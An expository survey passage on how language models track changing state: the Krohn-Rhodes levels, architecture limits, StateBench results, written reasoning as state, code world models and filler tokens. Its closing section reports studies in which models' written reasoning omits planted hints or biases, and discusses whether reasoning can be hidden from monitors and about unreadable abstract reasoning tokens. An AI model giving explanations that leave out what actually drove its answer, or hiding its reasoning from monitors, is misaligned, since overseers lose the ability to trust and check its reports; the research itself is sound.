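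An intervention could test this more directly. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach in it and the text then says "Put the watch into Box 1." An experimenter could run the same text with a plum instead of the peach, and copy only the activations at that instruction into the original run. The answer should then include the plum if the network stores the box's full contents at the instruction, but still include the peach if the network collects the objects at the end, because it would retrieve the peach from the first sentence.

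The failures in the table are useful evidence because they don't depend on any probe. A network that kept a separate record for each box should not lose track of the pill in Box 3 when the text describes removing the one in Box 0.

Tang and colleagues contrast their result with the permutation models, which build up merged rules from layer to layer. They suspect the difference comes from the texts. In the boxes task, the text gives the answer by name and each instruction names the object it affects, so a model can find the answer by looking up mentions, whereas "Swap b and c" doesn't name the values it moves. A version of the boxes task with instructions such as "Swap the contents of Box 0 and Box 1" would test this explanation.

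The difference in training may matter just as much. The permutation models were trained to give the state after every step, while ordinary text seldom requires a model to list the contents of seven boxes. The two studies also partly agree, since neither found a model that computes each state from the one before.

### Four levels of difficulty

The difference between naming a value and swapping two variables has an exact counterpart in theory. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state-tracking problems with a finite number of states into four levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

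| Level | Typical code | What determines the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | `let x = 4`, with no later change | The only assignment |
| Aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The latest assignment |
| Soluble | `x = x + 5` | The starting value and the sum of the changes |
| General | `x, y = y, x` | All the swaps, in order |

On the third level, the values wrap around like the hours on a clock, because there can be only finitely many.

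The levels come from a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. It shows that any finite automaton can be built as a chain of simple components, where each receives the input and the states of the components before it. R-trivial problems need only switches that flip once and stay flipped. Aperiodic problems also need flip-flops, which store the last value written to them. Soluble problems add counters that return to zero after a prime number of steps. General problems can require components that have no simpler parts and in which order matters.

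Swaps of three variables belong to the soluble level. Two counters, one that wraps around at two and one that wraps around at three, are enough to track all six arrangements. Some of the trained models computed parity, which is the first of these counters. Swaps require the hardest kind of component only when there are five or more variables.

The boxes task is much easier by this measure. Whether the watch is in Box 1 depends only on the latest instruction that put it there or took it away, so a flip-flop for each pair of object and box would be enough. A model can answer by finding that instruction, without updating a state at each step.

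### What each architecture can express

A fixed network can express a level if some setting of its weights solves the problems on that level at every length. Whether a transformer can express a level depends on how precisely it stores its numbers. The recurrent model in the table is Gated DeltaNet, a recent design whose recurrent state is a matrix.

| Architecture | Levels it can express |
|---|---|
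| Transformer with a fixed number of bits per number | R-trivial |
| The same, with more precision inside attention | R-trivial and part of aperiodic |
| Idealised transformer whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text | Up to soluble |
| Gated DeltaNet, standard version | Up to aperiodic, and some soluble problems |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | All four |
| Hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | All four |

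The idealised transformer attends only to the tokens that match best and gives them equal weight. It can find the latest assignment with one layer and count up to any given prime with a block of eight layers. Many researchers think the second row describes the problems on which real transformers can learn a method that works at any length. If so, they can't learn such a method for some problems that need only flip-flops. The first row depends on how the arithmetic is done, and some ways of rounding allow a little more.

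The difference between the two versions of Gated DeltaNet is easiest to see in a swap. In the general formula for a recurrent state, this model multiplies the old state by

A = α(I − βkkᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1, α controls how much of the old state survives, and β how strongly the model overwrites it. Suppose that two numbers in the state are 5 and 9, that α is 1, and that k is (1, −1)/√2. With β=1, the largest value in the standard version, both numbers become 7 and their difference is lost. With β=2, they become 9 and 5. Allowing β to go up to 2 gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue, which here means that it can reverse the sign of the difference between the two numbers.

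Rounding errors still let the standard version do some counting. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives an example in which the state starts as the pair (0.12, 0.15) and the network rounds every product to two decimal places. One step changes the pair to (0.11, 0.16) and the next changes it back, so the state records whether the number of steps is even or odd. With exact arithmetic, the two pairs would not alternate.

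### The conjecture behind the limit

The claim that transformers can't express the general level follows from an unproved conjecture about two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, using gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. In the circuits for NC¹, each gate has only two inputs, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. In both cases, the number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input's length.

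A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. Tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. So if such a transformer could track five objects in sequences of any length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Researchers generally assume the two classes differ, but no one had published a proof by early December 2026.

AI systems did settle other old questions about complexity that autumn, including whether VP and VNP differ. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, explains the result. It concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials, and doesn't decide what circuits of on–off gates can do with a fixed number of layers. The paper on the four levels, from the same month, still states its limit for transformers on the assumption that TC⁰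 and NC¹ differ.

Even if the conjecture is true, it only rules out a network that works at every sequence length. Each layer of a scan doubles the number of steps it covers, so 16 layers are enough in principle for 65,536 swaps. So when a large model fails after a few thousand updates, the cause may be what it learned in training.

### Hybrid models

Recurrent layers have the opposite weakness, because their state has a fixed size. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, prove that a combination can do things that neither kind of layer can do alone. A small example of their problem, which they call state-based recall, is this program:

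`bits = [0, 1, 0, 0]`

`a, b, c = 3, 1, 2`

`a, c = c, a`

`bits[a]`

After the swap, a is 2, and the entry at position 2 is 0 because Python counts from zero. The full problem has five variables, and both the list and the number of swaps can grow without limit. A transformer can look up an entry in a long list but, if the conjecture holds, can't follow all the swaps. A recurrent model can follow the swaps but can't store the list. A hybrid can use its recurrent layers to find the final value of a and then look up the entry with attention. It can also look up the entries for all five variables first and swap those.

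Small models trained on such programs behaved as expected. When they only had to follow swaps of five values, the recurrent model and the hybrid remained nearly perfect at every length, while the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly. Without negative eigenvalues, the recurrent model got 22% right after 128 updates, close to the 20% expected from guessing. When the models only had to look up one of 128 bits, the recurrent model got 68% right and the other two were nearly perfect. On the combined task, only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues succeeded throughout. The hybrid without them fell to 57% at the hardest setting, where guessing would give 50%.

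The programs used to train the models to follow swaps included lines that revealed the current values along the way. These lines gave the models practice at producing intermediate states, which they get much less often from ordinary text.

Merrill and colleagues also trained a full-size model, Olmo Hybrid, with 7 billion weights. Its design closely matches that of an existing transformer, Olmo 3, except that three of every four layers are recurrent. It reached the same score as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, it scored 76.9 with inputs of about 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3 when both used the same method of adapting to long texts.

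These gains don't show that the hybrid is better at following changing states. The theory suggests an advantage in running code, but after the second stage of training the two models had almost the same average on programming tests, 32.9 and 32.1. Better long-text scores could have other causes.

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) looked for more specific evidence by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to the same words. On average, the hybrid gave the correct next word about 4% more probability when it was a content word, such as a noun or verb, and about 2% more when it was a function word, such as "of" or "the". This advantage almost disappeared when the next word continued a long phrase repeated from earlier in the text. In tests with brackets, the transformer was better at predicting the bracket that closes an open pair.

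Li and Merrill suggest that the recurrent layers help the model follow who and what a text is about, though they call this speculative. In a separate test, the models read a text that gave two characters different attributes, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and then had to identify which character had one of the attributes. The hybrid was better than chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some. Li and Merrill call this entity tracking, but the attributes never change, so the test measures memory for a fact rather than the ability to update one.

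### StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also introduces StateBench, a set of problems on all four levels. The researchers generate a general problem that mixes swaps with ordinary assignments, then make easier versions by changing the kind of assignment. Where the general version copies one variable into another, the soluble version adds a number to the variable, the aperiodic version sets it to a constant, and the r-trivial version repeats its starting value. All versions of a problem therefore have the same number of variables and assignments. Problems range from 2 to 16 variables and from about ten to 64,000 assignments.

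A point in a program is sensitive if changing a variable there could affect the final result. In a typical r-trivial or aperiodic problem, only 8% of the steps were sensitive, because later assignments overwrite earlier ones. In soluble and general problems, the figure was about 75%, so looking up a few important lines is a poor strategy for them, though it is a good one for r-trivial and aperiodic problems. Many real Python functions from the CruxEval test had very low sensitivity and many others had very high sensitivity, so ordinary code seems to contain both kinds of problem.

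The researchers trained small models, with 275 million weights, on problems with up to 256 assignments and tested them on longer ones. Transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic levels but became unreliable on longer sequences, at about ten times the training length in the best case. They didn't fully learn the general level even at the lengths they had trained on. Gated DeltaNet was correct up to 64,000 assignments on the three easier levels, and hybrids did nearly as well. Both learned the general level at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet continued to work up to about ten times those lengths with negative eigenvalues, but without them it failed as soon as sequences were longer than those in training.

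The results only roughly match the theory. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues could in principle handle general problems of any length, but it didn't learn to do so in training. The standard version did better on the soluble problems than anyone had proved it could. A model can learn only what its architecture can express, but it may not learn all of that.

The same gap is larger in models trained on ordinary text. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid did well on r-trivial problems and got about 90% of aperiodic ones right. On general problems, both scored at chance (20%, with five possible answers) at every length. These figures are for each model's best of six wordings. Smaller models were nearly perfect on r-trivial problems about "magic numbers", a wording borrowed from RULER, but close to chance when the same assignments were presented as spreadsheet cells. Olmo Hybrid has the negative eigenvalues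 needed to track swaps, but it didn't learn to track them from ordinary text.

The researchers also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These had to write out the final values themselves. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On soluble and general problems, they got worse as the input grew and fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Prompts of that length contain hundreds or thousands of updates.

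The paper calls these models "reasoning LLMs" but doesn't specify how much reasoning they could write before answering, or whether they could use tools. Written reasoning and tools would both make long problems easier, so we can't tell from the scores how many updates the models can follow in their activations alone, or whether they failed on the longest inputs even with written reasoning.

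## Whether written reasoning works as state

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many swaps it can follow in its activations alone. It can get around this limit by writing the new arrangement after every swap. At each step, it then only has to find the latest arrangement and the next swap and combine them, which takes no more layers at the thousandth swap than at the first.

Each written token starts another pass through all the layers. It also carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, which nothing else in an ordinary transformer can do.

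### What writing makes possible

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) summarises a 2024 theorem about transformers with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per number. If such a transformer can write more tokens than a Boolean circuit has gates, it can solve any problem that the circuit can solve. This works because the model can write the output of one gate per token. Attention fetches the gate's inputs from the prompt or from earlier tokens, the network applies the gate, and the model writes 0 or 1. A circuit with a million gates therefore takes about a million tokens but no extra layers.

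Swaps take much less writing, since one written arrangement per swap is enough. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that, for every finite automaton, the number of written steps only has to grow in proportion to the input. That includes tracking five variables, which transformers probably can't do for inputs of every length without writing.

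Since models don't always learn what they could express, Zhang and colleagues trained small models similar to GPT-2 on three problems with 60 states each. The easiest was adding numbers modulo 60, and the hardest was tracking rearrangements of five objects. Transformers that had to answer without writing down intermediate states got worse as the sequences grew, and so did versions that reused their layers or paused before answering. A transformer that wrote down every state learned all three problems, even on sequences 100 times as long as its number of layers.

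It still didn't learn a method that works at every length. After it was trained on sequences of up to 20 steps, its accuracy was 99% at 20 steps, 53% at 23 and zero at 30. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had 100% accuracy at all three lengths.

On ordinary tasks, written reasoning helps most where each step depends on the one before. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks that found large gains on mathematics and symbolic logic, and much smaller gains or even losses elsewhere.

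### Changing a written number

Better answers with written steps don't prove that a model uses those steps. Zhu and colleagues tested whether Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model they trained to do long multiplication, used its written steps. It was nearly perfect when it wrote them out, but otherwise it had trouble with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

In one study, researchers removed words such as "digit" and "carry" from worked multiplication solutions, leaving only numbers and symbols. A model trained on these shorter solutions did at least as well as one trained on the full versions. The researchers also replaced the digits of each intermediate result with a single vector, and accuracy on multiplication hardly changed. The model evidently needed the intermediate results but not the words around them.

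Next the researchers changed individual numbers. To multiply 8,493 by 7, the model starts with 3 × 7 = 21, and writes the digit 1 and the carry 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model continued with the 4 and gave 59,471 instead of 59,451. They changed one number in each of 9,999 solutions to problems with two four-digit numbers, deleted everything after it, and let the model finish. In 7,383 cases (74%), the final answer was exactly what followed from the changed number.

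In about half of the failures, the model took a shortcut. In one, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7,967 by 1,000. The model adjusted the next digit but still gave 7,967,000 as the product without using the digits it had written, apparently because it had learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1.

Most of the other failures were mistakes in adding partial results or putting digits together, which a model can make even when it uses its written numbers. However, some of the changes were to the final result in the written steps, which the model only had to copy. The 74% figure is therefore a rough guide to how much the model relied on its text.

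The success rate was higher on a second task, in which the model had to find the route with the highest total through a grid of numbers. As it worked, it wrote down the best total for each square. But changing the total for a square off the best route often leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a model that ignored such a change would still pass.

### How a network reads the last written state

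Zhang and colleagues looked inside their models to see how the models get from one written state to the next. At each step, the last token in the text is the latest state. An attention head copies the next update to that position, and the multilayer perceptrons in the final layers combine the two. The 60 updates and 60 states make 3,600 combinations, and 60 of them lead to each new state.

A multilayer perceptron contains thousands of intermediate numbers called neurons. In the last layer, the researchers could match 90% of the neurons to one new state each, because each neuron became active mainly for the combinations that lead to its state. So the network works much like an automaton, with the transition rule in its weights and the current state in the text.

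The researchers then put errors into the written states. When an earlier state was wrong but the latest was right, the model still almost always gave the correct next state. When the latest was wrong, it gave the true next state only 1.7% of the time. Guessing among 60 states would also be right 1.7% of the time, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model worked out what follows from the wrong state. Better evidence for this is that the model's neurons respond to the combination of the latest state and the next update.

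This dependence on the text came from training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on examples in which the latest written state was sometimes wrong, its accuracy on such examples rose to 89.6%. A probe could still find the correct previous state in the activations at the wrong token. The researchers suggest that attention retrieves this state from an earlier position, where the network computed it before the wrong token appeared. The same kind of network can therefore take its state from the text or from its activations, depending on its training examples.

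### Code world models

The clearest case of written state is a model that writes out the variables of a program as it runs. Meta released one in September 2025, the Code World Model, which has 32 billion weights. *CWM* (2025) describes its training on records of real Python programs, including more than 120 million functions. Each record alternates between the values of the local variables and the line that Python runs next. Two dots stand for a value that hasn't changed. For the three-variable example, the model would write something like this:

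| Variables | Next line |
|---|---|
| None yet | `a, b, c = 1, 2, 3` |
| a=1, b=2, c=3 | `a, b = b, a` |
| a=2, b=1, c=`..` | `b, c = c, b` |
| a=`..`, b=3, c=1 | `return c` |

No interpreter is running. The model predicts both columns, so any mistake becomes part of the text from which it continues.

The task in CruxEval is to predict what a short Python function returns for a given input. The table shows the model's results for different ways of answering.

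| What the model writes before its answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing, in the trace format | 58.1% |
| Nothing, with an ordinary prompt | 66.6% |
| The full trace | 87.7% |
| Free reasoning in words | 94.3% |

Writing the trace raised accuracy by 30 percentage points over answering immediately in the same format. Free reasoning was even more accurate, but it used an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for a trace.

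Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, analysed the model's errors on CruxEval's 800 functions. The model got 85.0% right, ran out of space on 0.8%, and gave wrong answers on the rest. Strings (pieces of text) made up 46% of the outputs, but functions that return them accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Rahmani studied this separately with programs that apply several simple functions in sequence. Each of the 70 programs for numbers, lists and other non-string data used five functions, and the model got them all right. For strings, Rahmani kept only 15 functions that the model could carry out reliably on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The last column shows the expected accuracy if the model were equally reliable at every step.

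| String functions in a row | Actual accuracy | Accuracy expected from single functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

The model therefore does much worse than the normal accumulation of errors would predict. Hidden intermediate results explain little of this, because rewriting the failed programs to show more of them raised accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Rahmani blames how text is divided into tokens. For example, the characters `-.` form one token by themselves but belong to different tokens in `a-.-.b`, so a model that has to split that text at every `-.` can't find the separator by matching tokens.

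If this is right, a written state can be complete and correct but still hard for the network to use. The comparison doesn't fully prove this, because the string functions may also be harder in other ways, and it included only ten programs for each of the other kinds of data.

### Storing the state and choosing the next step

Rahmani also tested how long the model could follow five variables when every line of a program rearranges them all. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, even though it wrote out the values after each line. The errors usually began in the second column of the trace, where the model miscopied the next line of the program. In one example with three variables, the line was `a, b, c = b, a, c`, but the model wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b` and then updated the values correctly for the line it had written.

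When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and left the model to fill in only the values, the model was right 90% of the time after 128 steps. A wrong arrangement usually stays wrong, so this corresponds to about one mistake in 1,200 updates. The written state worked well, but the model failed at choosing which update to apply to it.

An interpreter keeps track of its position in the program as well as the variables, so choosing the next line also depends on state. The traces contain the text of each line but no line numbers. There are only 120 ways to rearrange five variables, so a program with 64 such lines will almost certainly repeat some of them. When the last line in the trace is a repeated one, its text doesn't determine which line comes next. This may be why the model lost its place, and numbering the lines would be a simple way to test that.

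*What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux et al., 2025) describes models that do receive their position in the program. One version of Llama 3.1 8B receives the program, the current line and the current values, and predicts the next line and the new values. Its prediction replaces the old state, so the model never receives a history of the run. On a program that simulates a four-bit binary counter, it made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. It got eight of nine runs of this program right, while a model that wrote and kept the whole history got four right.

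Once the researchers dropped the history, they had to decide what the state must contain. Suppose a loop goes through the letters a, b, a. If the current letter is a, the variables alone don't show whether the loop is starting or about to end. A model with the full history can work this out, but a model with only the current state needs a count of the repetitions, so the researchers added one.

Keeping the history helped on shorter programs. On CruxEval, the model that kept the full history scored 78.7%, the one that kept only the current state scored 73.3%, and a third that answered directly scored 49.3%. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two mainly to finding characters by their position in a string. The model with the full history could use its previous step as a hint, while the one with only the current state had to count from the start every time.

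A programmer can also choose the next step. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to commands such as going to the next line, running a whole function at once or jumping ahead to a chosen line. Their larger model predicted the resulting state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the main commands, so it can often skip intermediate states without writing them.

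A transformer can track state through only a limited number of steps without seeing it written out. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, trained a small Qwen model on Python sessions that rearrange five variables and occasionally print some of their values. When the commands were simple swaps, accuracy fell as the printed values became less frequent. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model failed if even one command came without a printed value.

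A recurrent model with negative eigenvalues learned the harder version and still worked when the sessions were longer and the printed values further apart than in training. One of its heads regularly used the setting that reverses differences between stored numbers, and restricting that head made predictions much worse. Restricting any other head had no effect. This model could keep the arrangement in its recurrent state between printed values, while the transformer depended on the text.

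### Filler tokens

Extra text can also help some models even when it contains no intermediate results. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 large models from 2025 and 2026 on arithmetic problems that they had to answer without written reasoning. In one condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 came between the question and the answer. This filler was the same for every problem, so it carried no information about any of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

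| Model | Nested arithmetic, without and with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8, 57.0 | 71.8, 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0, 61.7 | 96.0, 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5, 32.7 | 70.6, 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0, 9.7 | 69.6, 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8, 99.9 | 98.5, 100.0 |

Filler helped Claude Opus 4.6 most, raising its score on nested arithmetic from 61.7% to 91.7%. However, the researchers couldn't insert the filler into its answers themselves, as they could with Opus 4.5, and this may have affected which answers they counted. The effect also depends on the filler. Animal names helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code more than Fibonacci numbers did.

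Filler can't help in the same way as written results, because its tokens are fixed in advance. Nothing from the top layer gets back to the bottom one, so the number of layers still limits the longest possible chain of steps. Filler does give the network more positions to work at in parallel, and later positions can use the activations there through attention. If those activations contain intermediate results, the state is in the activations, and the text only provides the extra positions.

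*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports such results in two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to solve short chains of equations, such as "If ab=51 and da=2ab−21, what is 3da−79?" The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Adding dots after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

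The researchers converted the activations at each layer into tokens, as if that layer were the last. With dots, the intermediate values appeared across the dot positions, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. The same order appeared at a single position when there were no dots. When DeepSeek V3 wrote its steps out, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

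One test of whether the model used these values was to copy the cached vectors at the dots from one run into another, using pairs of questions that differed only in the middle value and its consequences. This changed the answer 35% of the time, but the new answer matched the other question's answer only 6% of the time. Still, the other question's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th in the model's ranking of possible tokens. The vectors at the dots therefore affect the answer and contain something specific to the question. The effect may be small because the last token can still attend to the question itself.

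Filler tokens can help a model even when they hold no intermediate results. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without worked examples, filler helped even if the filler tokens were prevented from attending to the question, so the activations at those tokens can't have contained any work on the problem. The filler may have helped by changing how the model distributes its attention.

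### State and explanation

Researchers can test whether a model uses its text as state by changing something in the text, such as a carry in a multiplication. Whether the text explains the model's answer is a different question, which they can test by changing something that might have influenced the model, such as a hint in the prompt, and checking whether the text mentions it.

Models often fail the second test. Brauer and colleagues summarise experiments in which models gave plausible reasons for their answers but did not mention biases that researchers had planted in the prompt. In other experiments, reasoning models that used a hint often mentioned it in less than 20% of cases, though the rate was much higher in some settings.

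The text can be a state despite these omissions, as Levy and colleagues argue. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor thinks the answer is C. The model writes a calculation with a mistake that leads to C and never mentions the professor. If changing a number in the calculation changes the answer, the model is using the calculation. The professor's opinion influenced the answer by influencing which calculation the model wrote.

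A text can also give valid reasons that the model didn't need. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which researchers could decode a model's final answer from its activations long before a reader could tell the answer from its written reasoning. The remaining steps may have made no difference to the answer, but to find out, someone would have to edit them and check whether the answer changes.

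The same kind of written step can also be state in one place and not in another. The small Qwen model used the carry when multiplying by 7 but not when multiplying by 1,000, and a reader can't see this difference in the text.

Brauer and colleagues also cite an argument that when a task can't be done without writing, it is hard for models to hide their reasoning from someone monitoring it. The limit on layers partly supports this argument, but which tasks require writing depends on the model. The small Qwen model needed written steps for three-digit multiplication, while GPT-5.5 solved 98.5% of four-digit multiplication problems with reasoning switched off and no filler.

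The tokens don't have to be readable either. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) introduces abstract tokens that a model learns to reason with in place of ordinary language. Because the model chooses these tokens itself, they can pass results from one run of the network to the next, which a fixed row of dots can't do. They can serve as state in the same way as a written carry, but a reader would need to decode them.
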